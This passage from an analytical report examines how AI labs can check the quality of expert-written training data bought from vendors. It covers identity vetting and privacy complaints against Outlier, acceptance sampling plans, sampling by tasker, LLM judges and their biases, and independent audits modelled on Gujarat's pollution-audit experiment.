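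More impostors get in if they can try again under new names. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, 19 percent of impostors will be in after two attempts and 41 percent after five. In practice, attempts aren't independent. An impostor with a bad forgery may fail every time, while one who finds a method that works can sell it to others. The vendor can limit repeat attempts by looking for applicants who share a device, phone number or face. Persona sells a tool for finding such links between accounts and says GLG uses it to investigate possible fraud networks.

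Banning all second attempts would also exclude the 45 real doctors. A short call with a staff member could prevent this for most of them.

Accounts that change hands can undo the screening entirely. Suppose 2 percent of the doctors' accounts pass to someone else each month. After six months, about 98 of the 855 will have a new user. Adding the original 10 impostors gives 108 of 865 accounts, or 12.5 percent, a larger share of impostors than among the applicants.

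A monthly face check that catches 90 percent of these handovers would keep the number of new users below about 20. But if it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of the real doctors each month, about 227 of the 855 would be flagged at least once in six months. With an error rate of 0.5 percent, the number would be about 25. A check that is accurate enough to use once at sign-up may therefore be much too inaccurate to repeat every month.

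The vendor and the lab also care about different mistakes. If the vendor rejects a real doctor, it has to recruit another, perhaps with a deadline approaching. If it admits an impostor, it gains someone who can start immediately, and the lab gets the bad ratings. Suppose the vendor loosens the check so that it catches only 60 percent of impostors and rejects only 1 percent of doctors. The vendor now has 931 people instead of 865, including 40 impostors, and can still truthfully tell the lab that everybody passed verification.

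### What vendors say about their own vetting

Turing, one of the main vendors of expert work, says on its website that an unnamed leading lab asked it on a Wednesday afternoon for experts in more than 30 fields. Turing says it had brought over 1,200 people onto its platform by that evening and delivered the project on Friday. It also says every expert had passed an AI video interview adapted to their background, along with identity and compliance checks, and that "quality was not traded for speed".

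Turing could have done this honestly if it had checked most of those people in advance. Checking them all after the order arrived would have been much harder. If confirming a degree takes 15 minutes of staff time, 1,200 confirmations take 300 hours, and few university registrars answer on a Wednesday evening. Turing says its vetting includes screening by credential, practical tests and, for complex or high-stakes roles, interviews with human experts, but it doesn't mention contacting universities or licensing bodies. A lab placing such an order should ask how many of the degrees were confirmed with the universities, and when.

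Turing also says that clients can review and select experts individually or let Turing choose. A lab that reviews experts itself could look up a few licences or interview some people, though a lab in a hurry may prefer to leave the choice to Turing.

Persona says that GLG's "incidents involving suspicious activity" fell by 90 percent within a year of GLG adopting Persona's checks. The case study gives no number of incidents and describes identity fraud as "never rampant", so this could be a fall from ten cases to one. GLG may also have missed some impostors. According to Persona, the process takes less than three minutes, and people who apply to GLG without an invitation face stricter steps, including an ID scan and a selfie. It makes sense for a data vendor to concentrate on uninvited applicants too, since an impostor is more likely to answer a public advertisement than to be a professor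 the vendor contacted at a university address.

### The complaints about Outlier's checks

Repeated face checks are one of the few direct ways to find out whether an account has changed hands. They are also among the practices in noyb's complaints about Outlier. The group's announcement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, says that Scale "forces workers to go through an invasive biometric verification to earn money".

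Each of the five complaints is on behalf of one worker. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) lists the three grievances they share: trackers on workers' devices, biometric checks by Persona, and requests for personal data that Scale allegedly never answered. Workers have to send Persona identity documents and video of their faces. According to *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, noyb objects in the complaints that these checks are invasive and that Outlier repeats them without explanation. Research by DiPLab and Reversing.Works, two groups that worked with noyb, drew on 35 interviews, mostly with people who had degrees (Carrer, 2026, *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*, in Italian).

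Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that Scale says it uses these tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential project information and pay people accurately. Its privacy policy discloses that Scale and Persona may collect selfies, ID images and recordings at sign-up and periodically afterwards.

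Scale's argument that contributors consent is a weak defence if people lose work by refusing. On some projects, Outlier also takes images of workers' screens about once a minute, and contributors who refuse can't do paid sessions on those projects. Popular AI points out that Scale's own notice about this monitoring relies on "legitimate interests" under EU privacy law rather than consent. That legal ground requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights.

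That balance should differ by tool. Advertising trackers from TikTok or Facebook don't help establish who is at the keyboard, so a lab would lose nothing if Outlier removed them. Face checks do help, but their number matters. In the earlier example, monthly checks on 865 people would produce about 5,200 face scans in six months to find roughly 100 accounts that had changed hands. A vendor could collect far fewer by checking a small random group each month, plus anyone whose hours and writing style had both changed. It could also tell people why it was checking them and delete the images once it had determined whether the account had changed hands. Outlier's policy allows Scale to keep verification data for up to two years after a contributor's last interaction.

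Intrusive checks could also make the data worse by driving away genuine experts. A surgeon with plenty of other work can walk away from a third face scan, while an impostor with no better offer will put up with it. GLG worried about losing experts this way, but Persona says the vast majority completed its check on the first attempt. However, that check was quick, and GLG's experts weren't also having their screens recorded.

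### Whether credentials predict good data

All this checking is worthwhile only if people with the right credentials produce better data. The answer probably depends on the task.

Experts have a large advantage on hard technical questions. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues created GPQA, a set of such questions in biology, physics and chemistry, all multiple-choice. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65 percent right. Skilled people from other fields got 34 percent, even though they could search the web and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question. Random guessing would have given a score of 25 percent. The question writers earned bonuses for questions that experts could answer and outsiders couldn't, so the gap on ordinary work is probably smaller.

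Several untrained people can replace an expert on simple labelling tasks. In 2008, Rion Snow and colleagues had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rate the emotions in news headlines. Averaging about four workers' ratings matched the quality of one expert's, because different people's random mistakes tend to cancel out. Averaging wouldn't work for a medical question on which most untrained people share a wrong belief, such as that antibiotics cure colds.

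Research on ordinary hiring gives more reason to test people directly. In a 1998 review, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between years of education and job performance at 0.10, compared with 0.54 for work samples. Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the work-sample figure to 0.33 in 2022, still much higher than the figure for education. But these studies mostly compare people who already have the same job, so they don't imply that a surgeon's medical degree is unimportant, since everyone in the comparison has one.

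Qualified people can also produce bad data, and Humanity's Last Exam includes some that academics wrote. A licence may not show that someone has the expertise a task needs. A dermatologist and a cardiologist are both licensed doctors, but the lab would want the cardiologist to judge advice about chest pain. Writing a clear rubric is a separate skill that doctors don't learn at medical school.

A lab could measure how much a credential improves the data it orders by having 20 licensed doctors and 20 medical students who had passed a supervised test rate the same 200 medical answers. Senior specialists would then grade the ratings without knowing who gave them. If the students did as well as the doctors, the lab could stop paying extra for licences on that kind of work and spend the money on better tests. If the doctors did much better, the lab would have a good reason to insist that the vendor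 confirm every licence.

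## Acceptance sampling of delivered batches

A lab that isn't sure who made a batch can still read part of it before paying. Acceptance sampling means deciding from that part whether to take the whole batch. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, Bell Telephone Laboratories developed sampling tables in the late 1920s and early 1930s, and the US military wrote its own in the Second World War because it couldn't inspect every munition. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the method on training data.

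### One plan, worked through

The lab first writes down what counts as a defect. For a chemistry problem, that might be a wrong answer key, a copied question or a solution with a missing step, but not a typing error. The lab then draws n items at random, has experts mark each one as sound or defective, and accepts the batch if at most c are defective.

The earlier rule, refusing a batch if any of 20 inspected items is bad, is a plan with n = 20 and c = 0. If honest mistakes spoil 2 percent of a careful vendor's items, the lab would refuse a third of that vendor's batches.

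A more forgiving plan has n = 200 and c = 7. If p is the share of defective items in the batch, the chance that the lab accepts it is

P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up from k = 0 to k = c

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n, and each term is the chance of finding exactly k defects. The table compares this plan with two that use only 50 items.

| Defective items in the batch | n = 200, c = 7 | n = 50, c = 2 | n = 50, c = 1 |
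|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 99.9 percent accepted | 99 percent | 91 percent |
| 2 percent | 95 percent | 92 percent | 74 percent |
| 4 percent | 45 percent | 68 percent | 40 percent |
| 6 percent | 8 percent | 42 percent | 19 percent |
| 8 percent | 1 percent | 23 percent | 8 percent |

Graphing one of these columns gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. Its two most important points show the risk of refusing a good batch, called the producer's risk, and the risk of accepting a bad one, called the consumer's risk. If the lab considers 2 percent acceptable and 8 percent unacceptable, the first plan has a producer's risk of 5 percent and a consumer's risk of 1 percent. Buyers in manufacturing usually aim for a producer's risk of 5 percent and a consumer's risk of 10 percent.

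With 50 items, the lab can't keep both risks that low. If it allows two defects in the sample, it accepts almost a quarter of the bad batches, and if it allows only one, it rejects a quarter of the good ones. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page from the US standards agency's handbook, works through a similar plan that samples 52 items and allows up to three defects. A buyer using it would accept 98 percent of batches with 2 percent defects, but also 39 percent of those with 8 percent.

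The larger sample is affordable for an expensive order. If an expert earns $65 an hour and takes 20 minutes per item, inspecting 200 items costs about $4,300, which is less than 1% of the $500,000 price of a batch of 10,000 items at $50 each.

Distinguishing two similar defect rates requires a much larger sample. For batches of 1,000 items, Klie and colleagues looked for a plan that would accept at least 99 percent of batches with a 1 percent error rate and at most 10 percent of those with a 3 percent error rate. Under their plan, a reviewer inspects 428 of the 1,000 items and accepts the batch if no more than eight have errors.

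### Small batches and samples with no defects

The formula above, called the binomial, treats every draw as if the batch were endless. In a small batch, each defect the lab draws leaves noticeably fewer behind. The exact formula is then the hypergeometric. For N items of which D are defective, it is

P(accept) = Σ C(D, k) C(N − D, n − k) / C(N, n), added up from k = 0 to k = c

Klie and colleagues give the usual rule of thumb that the binomial distribution should be used only when the sample is less than a tenth of the batch. A sample of 200 items is well within that limit for a batch of 10,000 but exceeds it for a batch of 1,000. In the smaller batch, the chance of accepting 2 percent defects is 97 percent, not the 95 percent that the binomial gives.

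Finding no defects in a sample is weaker evidence than it seems. If a fraction p of the items are defective, the chance of drawing n sound items in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. By this "rule of three", a lab that finds no defects in n items can be about 95 percent confident that the true defect rate is below 3/n. For 50 items the limit is 6 percent, so a batch of 10,000 could still contain nearly 600 defective items. For 200 items the limit is 1.5 percent, or 150 defective items in the same batch, so someone could deliberately plant a few dozen and stay well below it.

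A lab can inspect fewer items by checking them one at a time and stopping when the answer is clear. Klie and colleagues tried this on CoNLL 2003, a public collection of sentences in which people had labelled the names, and 6.4 percent of the sentences had errors. Under their strict settings, a plan with a fixed sample required 585 sentences, while inspecting in sequence took an average of 92 because the error rate was clearly too high. On a set of film reviews with 2 percent errors, a borderline rate under those settings, the number of items inspected fell less, from 682 to 462.

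### Changing the inspection as the vendor's record changes

So far the lab has judged every batch as if it had never dealt with the vendor before. Under ISO 2859-1, the international standard for this kind of inspection, earlier results determine how strictly the buyer inspects the next batch. IFS's *Acceptance Sampling*, a help page for business software, sets out the rules in the 1999 edition:

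- The buyer starts with normal inspection and switches to tightened inspection after refusing two batches out of any five or fewer in a row.
- Under tightened inspection, five acceptances in a row take the supplier back to normal. After five refusals, the buyer stops accepting batches by sampling until the supplier improves.
- A supplier with steady production can earn reduced inspection, which uses a smaller sample. In most plans with c of 2 or more, this takes ten consecutive batches good enough to pass a stricter limit. One refusal ends it.

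The buyer chooses an acceptance quality limit, the worst average defect rate it will tolerate. For a limit of 1.5 percent and batches of 3,201 to 10,000 items, the standard's usual plan for normal inspection is the one above, with n = 200 and c = 7. Tightened inspection still samples 200 items but allows only five defects.

*Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a formula for the share of batches a buyer would accept in the long run when it switches between normal and tightened inspection. A vendor with 2 percent defects would see its acceptance rate fall only from 95 to 94 percent. For a vendor with 4 percent, it would fall from 45 to 19 percent, because that vendor would almost always be under tightened inspection. (This leaves out the rule about stopping altogether, which would make things even worse for the second vendor.)

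That difference can change what a vendor finds profitable. For example, a vendor might save $20,000 a batch by letting defects rise from 2 to 4 percent, and spend $30,000 rechecking each batch that is refused. If every batch gets normal inspection, the extra refusals cost the vendor about $15,000 a batch, so it makes more money with the lower quality. With switching, they cost about $22,500 a batch, which is more than the vendor saves.

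A final draft of the new edition from ISO (2025), the International Organization for Standardization, openly describes this aim as putting "economic and psychological pressure" on the producer by refusing batches. It also states that the acceptance quality limit is not a desirable level of quality. A vendor may still treat the limit as a quota, and a lab that would be unhappy with 1.5 percent should choose a lower one.

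Rewarding a good record with lighter inspection creates a risk of quality fade once the vendor has earned the lab's trust. ISO's draft third edition of *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) goes further by letting buyers skip inspection of some batches entirely. A supplier can qualify after ten batches that meet the criteria, and the buyer then inspects two in every five. The buyer must choose these at random so the supplier can't know which batches will be skipped. A lab buying data can add another safeguard by keeping the skipped batches and inspecting a few later.

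Switching works only over a long run of batches from one producer using one process. Many data orders are too short for this, and the specification often changes between batches. A lab could divide an order of 10,000 items into ten batches of 1,000, but the standard's usual sample from each would be 80 items, so the lab would have to inspect 800 items instead of 200.

### The lab has to draw the sample

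These probabilities mean little if the vendor chooses the 200 items, as with a vendor's own quality figures. The lab should wait until it has the complete batch, then choose the items with a random number generator. It should not just read the first 200 in the file, because the vendor may have put the best work first.

If the lab returns a refused batch with a list of the defects it found, the vendor can correct only those defects and resubmit the batch. The lab therefore has to draw a fresh sample from each resubmitted batch.

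A vendor can sometimes get a defective batch accepted by resubmitting it unchanged. A batch with 4 percent defects has a 45 percent chance of passing, so a vendor that submitted it three times would have an 83 percent chance of getting it accepted. A lab can prevent this by comparing the new batch with the old one, asking what the vendor rechecked, and allowing fewer defects on the second attempt.

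### When inspectors make mistakes

The calculations above assume that inspectors are always right. In practice an inspector may overlook a wrong answer key or object to a correct one. Sensitivity is the share of defective items that inspectors catch, and specificity is the share of sound items that they pass. If q is the share of items they mark as defective, the true defect rate is

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

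This is the earlier formula for a hurried reviewer's pass rate, rearranged to estimate the defect rate. Suppose the lab's experts catch 80 percent of defects and pass 97 percent of sound items. If they mark 18 of 200 items as defective, or 9 percent, the corrected estimate of the defect rate is 7.8 percent. If they mark nine, or 4.5 percent, the corrected estimate is 1.9 percent.

In the second case, most of the reported defects are false alarms. Under the uncorrected plan, the lab would accept a batch with 2 percent defects only 31 percent of the time instead of 95 percent, and an honest vendor would be right to complain.

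Raising c from 7 to 14 would bring the chance of accepting that batch back to 96 percent, but it would also raise the chance of accepting a batch with 8 percent defects from 1 percent to about 18 percent. To reduce both risks, the lab needs a larger sample or better inspection. It can improve inspection at little cost by having a second expert recheck only the items the first one marked. This removes many false alarms but doesn't catch defects the first expert missed.

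The correction depends on accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If specificity is 95 percent rather than 97, the 18 marked items imply a defect rate of 5.3 percent instead of 7.8. A lab can measure sensitivity and specificity with planted items, as it would for a vendor's reviewers, but a few dozen are too few to distinguish 95 percent from 97.

The contract also needs a rule for when experts disagree about whether an item is defective, because the defect rate can depend heavily on that rule, as it did for Humanity's Last Exam. A lab and a vendor could agree to count an item as defective if two out of three experts independently say it is, and name an outside auditor to settle disputes.

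### When a few taskers cause most of the defects

Klie and colleagues assume that errors occur independently, but caution that this may not hold because annotations can depend on the annotator. ISO's draft similarly defines a batch as material produced under essentially the same conditions. Work from a hundred taskers at home, some careful and some copying from a chatbot, hardly meets that definition.

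Suppose 100 chemists write 100 problems each, and two of them submit only spam, so 2 percent of the batch is defective. A random sample of 200 problems will contain about two from each chemist, including about four spam items, so the lab will probably accept the batch. The sample's estimate of the overall defect rate is correct. But if those two chemists wrote all the electrochemistry problems, every electrochemistry problem in the batch is worthless, and the lab may believe that only 2 percent are.

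The same sample also gives too much confidence about the next batch. If each item independently had a 2 percent chance of being bad, a batch of 10,000 would almost never contain 4 percent bad items. If instead 2 percent of the people the vendor recruits are spammers, a new group of 100 has about a 14 percent chance of including at least four.

Reading many items from a few people is worse still. Suppose eight of 100 taskers are spammers, and the lab picks ten taskers at random and reads 20 items from each. There is a 42 percent chance that it picks none of the spammers. It would then find no defects in 200 items and, by the rule of three, estimate a defect rate below 1.5 percent when the actual rate is 8 percent.

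Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size. If the lab reads m items from each selected tasker, its n items are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The value of ρ is 0 if a tasker's items are no more alike than anyone else's, and 1 if each person's work is either all good or all bad. In the example ρ is close to 1, so 200 items are worth about ten. Even with ρ at 0.1, they would be worth only 69.

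A better approach is to sample by tasker as well as by item. The lab could read five items from each of the 100 taskers and investigate anyone with two or more defects. This rule would always flag someone who submits only spam, and would have only a 0.4 percent chance of flagging a careful chemist with a 2 percent error rate. It would have only a 47 percent chance of flagging someone who spoils 30 percent of their items, so the lab should also read more items from anyone with a single defect.

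Sampling each writer's work separately takes 500 inspections instead of 200, but it lets the lab remove one person's work and keep the rest of the batch. Each item needs a code identifying its writer, and these codes are less reliable if people share or rent accounts. The lab also has to weight each writer's results by how much they wrote when it calculates the batch's overall defect rate, so that someone who contributed 20 items doesn't count as much as someone who contributed 500.

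### What to inspect in preference data

An expert who disagrees with a label in a preference comparison may just have different tastes rather than have found a defect. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe checking against experts as the usual method in the industry.

If 80 percent of people prefer answer A, a careful tasker and a careful expert will agree only 68 percent of the time. In a sample of 200 such comparisons, they would disagree on about 64. A lab that counted each disagreement as a defect and allowed at most seven per sample would reject almost every batch.

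The lab can instead inspect whether the tasker followed the instructions. If the specification puts accuracy ahead of style, choosing a well-written answer that contains a false claim is a defect, regardless of the tasker's taste. If taskers have to give reasons, an inspector can check whether each reason is true and fits the choice. A tasker who writes "B is shorter" when B is twice as long wasn't paying attention. *MultiWorldBench* (2026) describes a similar test for a dataset of human judgments about generated video. Inspectors check whether each judgment follows the instructions and whether the video supports it.

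The lab can still judge each tasker by their total number of agreements with an expert. Over those 200 comparisons, a careful tasker should agree with the expert about 136 times, and one who answers at random about 100 times. With a cutoff of 118, the lab would misjudge either of them less than 1 percent of the time. The earlier method, in which taskers repeat some comparisons, doesn't need an expert.

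### AI models as inspectors

A model can read all 10,000 items for less than experts charge to read 200. How far a lab can trust the model's judgments depends on the task, and early tests produced very different results.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose between pairs of chatbot answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4's choices matched those of human experts 85 percent of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65 percent of the time. Some of the models tested also often rated padded answers higher.

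*JudgeBench* (Sijun Tan and colleagues, 2024) made the task harder by using difficult questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, and pairing an objectively correct answer with an incorrect one. GPT-4o did little better than guessing, and o1-preview, a reasoning model, chose correctly about 75 percent of the time. Current models are far more capable, so these scores are a poor guide to how accurate an inspector would be today. But the contrast between the two studies shows that a model that agrees with people about which answer reads better may still be unable to tell which one is right.

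Models can also favour text like their own. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models rated their own summaries higher than those written by other models or people, even when human judges saw no difference in quality. The better a model was at recognizing its own writing, the more it favoured it. This bias is a problem when a model is used to catch taskers who paste in chatbot text.

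A lab can measure a model's sensitivity and specificity the same way it measures a person's, but it should do so separately for each kind of defect. A model might catch 95 percent of human arithmetic mistakes but only 40 percent of the wrong answers that taskers copied from a similar model, and an average would hide the lower rate. The lab should also show the model each pair of answers in both orders and send the pair to a person if the verdict changes.

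Models are most useful for finding suspicious items for people to check, as in the reviews of Humanity's Last Exam. But to measure quality, Klie and colleagues recommend random sampling, because the items that software selects may not be typical of the rest.

Model screening and expert sampling can be combined. Suppose 400 of 10,000 items are defective, and a model catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the sound ones. Experts would have to read 840 flagged items to find 360 defects. They could then read a random 200 of the 9,160 items that the model passed. If they found no defects in that sample, the rule of three would put the number remaining below about 140, compared with the actual 40.

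### Sample sizes and thresholds in published projects

Labs' contracts with vendors are private, so papers about datasets are the best evidence of what buyers do. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of such papers, found that only 18 percent of those with human annotation reported an error rate. The median sample was 200 items and the median error rate was 6 percent. Under the 200-item plan above, a lab would reject a batch with a 6 percent defect rate 92 percent of the time, although the papers may have counted smaller faults as errors than the plan does.

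A sample of 200 also leaves considerable uncertainty. Klie and colleagues calculate that for a batch of 1,000 with a 5 percent error rate, the margin of error is about 2.75 percentage points with a sample of that size and 4 points with a sample of 100.

Some projects state a rule for each batch:

| Project | What inspectors check | When the project rejects a batch |
|---|---|---|
| *MultiWorldBench* | A random 20 percent | More than 10 percent errors |
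| *ChiQA* (2022) | 20 percent, which experts label again | Accuracy below 90 percent |
| *xView* (2018) | Six areas, each of one square kilometre | Precision below 75 percent or recall below 95 percent |

A 10 percent limit on defective items is lenient. If inspectors read 200 items from a batch of 1,000 and accept the batch when no more than 20 are defective, a batch with 8 percent defective items will pass about nine times in ten.

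Inspecting a fixed share of each batch is also an odd choice, because a sample's reliability depends mainly on how many items it contains. Twenty percent of a 100-item batch is only 20 items, and a batch with 15 percent defects would have roughly a 40 percent chance of passing. Twenty percent of a 10,000-item batch is 2,000 items, far more than the lab needs to judge the whole batch.

xView, a set of labelled satellite images, had different limits for missed objects and wrong marks. Workers had to find at least 95 percent of the objects that experts had marked, but up to a quarter of their own marks could be wrong. A lab could also set separate limits for different mistakes, for instance by allowing 5 percent of rubrics to have unclear wording but only 1 percent to reward an unsafe procedure.

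ChiQA, a Chinese dataset of questions about images, is the closest of these examples to a lab buying from vendors. Three outsourced groups labeled data independently, and the same experts checked all their labels. After three rounds, the group with the best average accuracy got the rest of the work. This gives each group a strong reason to do well in the trial, but the winner has much less reason afterwards unless the experts keep rejecting bad batches.

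Other projects inspect work mainly to help the people doing it. For *AEGIS* (2024), a dataset for training safety filters, project leads rechecked at least 15 of every 100 items, two or three times a week, and sent each annotator corrections with explanations. *AIMS.au* (2025), a dataset of companies' statements on modern slavery, used a random sample of ten statements a week for corrections and feedback. Ten statements are enough to spot a common misunderstanding, but finding no errors in them would still be consistent with a defect rate of about 25 percent.

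AI companies' reports on their own models usually give less detail. Meta's Llama 2 paper (Touvron et al., 2023) is a partial exception. Meta found that model performance could differ markedly depending on which platform or vendor supplied the data, and recommended checking even vendor-supplied data. To check its own demonstrations, Meta compared 180 human-written examples with the model's answers and found that the model's were often just as good.

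## Independent audits and who pays the auditor

A lab that inspects 200 items from a batch learns roughly how many are bad, but not whether the vendor already knew. An auditor can find that out by also examining the vendor's records of how people made the data.

### What the vendor's records can show

Four kinds of record are especially useful:

- Worker records show who joined the project, which checks each person passed, and when.
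- Payment logs show whom the vendor paid, how much, and for how many hours or items.
- Edit histories show how an item changed between the tasker's first draft and delivery.
- Review decisions show who passed or rejected each item, and when.

An auditor can compare a vendor's reported working times with its payment logs and bank statements. If a rubric takes 90 minutes, a batch of 1,000 needs about 1,500 hours. A payment log that covers only 700 hours means that taskers rushed, worked unpaid or had help from people who aren't in the log. A payment to another data company would suggest subcontracting. A dishonest vendor could invent working times in a spreadsheet, but it would struggle to make them match its bank statements.

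The auditor can also search delivered batches for items by people the vendor dismissed for cheating. That would help settle whether the spam in Scale's project for Google ever reached Google. If the vendor delivered an item unchanged after a reviewer rejected it, someone at the vendor had judged it bad. A manager may have overruled the reviewer for a good reason, so the auditor should ask why the vendor delivered it before calling this concealment.

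Sometimes the records an auditor needs don't exist. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025), based on interviews with 20 experts on data for automated driving, lists "limited review and logging" among 18 recurring problems. A lab that wants an audit should therefore specify in the contract, before work starts, which logs the vendor must keep.

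As in acceptance sampling, the auditor has to pick items and records at random. The Chinese article *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (Z Finance, 2026) describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several subcontractors until each item paid only 1.5 to 3 yuan. Workers labelled the first 5 percent carefully and padded out the rest, which an audit of only the first items would have missed.

### When the vendor hires the auditor

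If a vendor pays an auditor $10,000 for a report and may order five more, a critical report could cost the auditor $50,000 in future work. Other vendors may also avoid an auditor known to be strict. A vendor that only wants a clean report has no reason to pay for thorough work, so careful auditors lose business to cheaper ones.

Financial auditors and credit-rating agencies often face the same conflict of interest. The best evidence on how to reduce it comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat.

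### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat had required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from a certified firm, which the plant chose and paid. Auditors had to visit three times a year and measure pollution. The regulator could ban dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

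Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
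- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks, but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but 59 percent exceeded it in back-checks. Auditors seem to have made up numbers that wouldn't attract attention, since 73 percent of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of back-check readings.

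Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut this to about 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better auditors.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up, but the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit, so those slightly over it had less to fear from an honest report. A data vendor would probably respond similarly and fix the faults that cost it money.

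The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay doesn't help if a plant can still bribe its auditor with little risk, and random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they had their own effect, but this evidence is weaker because the bonuses began everywhere in the reformed group at the same time.

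According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study, Gujarat's regulator in 2012 approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecks, and put them into force in January 2015.

### Applying the four changes to a data vendor

A lab could choose the auditor itself rather than leave the choice to the vendor, but the lab isn't neutral either. It saves money if an audit gives it grounds to refuse a batch, while the employee who buys the data may want a clean report to meet a quarterly target. Several labs could instead pay into a shared fund, whose manager would pick auditors at random from a list accepted by both labs and vendors. The auditor should report to someone at the lab other than the employee who buys the data.

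The fund would set the fee in advance and pay it whatever the auditor found. At the rates used earlier, having experts read 200 items costs about $4,300, and checking the payment logs would add to that, so an auditor who offers to do the whole job for $2,000 is probably planning to skip some of it.

In a back-check, a second group of experts would re-annotate a random 40 of the auditor's 200 items. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes a suitable procedure. Two experts labelled each item independently, in random order and without seeing the original label or a model's answer. They then discussed their disagreements and resolved nearly all. For most of the labels they changed, at least one expert had initially missed a contradiction, so a back-check without discussion would have been less accurate.

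Data is easier to back-check than pollution in one respect, because a delivered item stays the same while a plant's emissions vary from day to day. Preference comparisons are harder to back-check, since no instrument can measure which answer is better. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), annotators clearly disagreed about roughly 39 percent of the 10,000 pairs in one dataset. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the typical annotator is also inconsistent across similar prompts.

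The direction of the disagreements can still reveal a lenient auditor. Over five audits, the second group would recheck 200 items. If the auditor passed 24 items that the second group failed, and failed only 4 that the second group passed, the auditor is probably too lenient. If the counts were 15 and 13, ordinary differences in judgment would be a better explanation.

Paying auditors for accuracy would work best for facts that two people can check in the same way, such as whether an answer key is wrong or whether the vendor verified a worker's degree. On matters of taste, paying auditors to agree with a second group would just teach them to guess what that group likes.

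### Secret test submissions

Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) that describes a different way to test a monitor. The principal secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A lab could do this by submitting bad work to its own vendor.

For example, the lab could ask three chemists to join its project as ordinary taskers and have each mix 20 chatbot-written answers into their honest work. If 25 of the 60 fake answers turned up in delivered batches, the vendor's checks had stopped the other 35, or 58 percent. If the vendor dismissed one of the chemists in the third week, the lab would also see whether the vendor pulled her earlier answers and told the lab.

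This could produce evidence of concealment without a whistleblower. The lab would know the answers were fake, and the dismissal would show that the vendor knew about the cheating. If the vendor then assured the lab that nobody had used a chatbot, the lab could prove otherwise. But three testers wouldn't show much about how many real taskers cheat.

The contract should say that such tests may happen, without giving dates. Otherwise, the vendor could fairly complain that the lab paid people to break the vendor's rules. The lab also has to remove the fake answers before training. It can test credential checks by having someone without the required licence apply under their own name, which avoids forging a diploma. It can test an auditor by secretly adding known bad items to the auditor's sample.

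### Client secrecy and workers' privacy

An auditor at a data vendor could see confidential information, such as a lab's unreleased plans and taskers' passports. Pollution auditors had little access to such information because they took samples from chimneys and drains.

An auditor who works for two rival labs might learn what both are building. To reduce this risk, the vendor could keep each client's records separate and let the auditor read them only on the vendor's premises. The auditor could report the number of faults and the codes of the faulty items without describing the project.

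The vendor can also replace taskers' names with codes. If the auditor needs to confirm identities or degrees, it can inspect the evidence for 30 randomly chosen people without taking copies. Vendors should tell taskers about audits before the taskers sign up, particularly after the privacy complaints about Outlier.

Auditors also need expertise, which can be hard to find. An engineering college can repeat a pollution reading with standard equipment, but few organizations can recheck thousands of cardiology answers. Many of those that can are rival vendors, which have an incentive to find faults. University departments might be a better choice.

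A lab also can't shut down a vendor as a regulator can, although it can withhold payment or leave. That threat is strong while AI labs provide most of Mercor's revenue. According to 茄子, Mercor expects the labs' share to fall below a third by 2030, so labs may find it easier to insist on audit rights now than later.

### What outside checks of human-made data have found

Researchers have rechecked several public datasets, using people, models or both. HH-RLHF, the preference dataset that Wu used, has had several such checks:

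- For *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three annotators read 50 examples from a filtered set and marked a preferred answer as wrong if it contained an inaccuracy.
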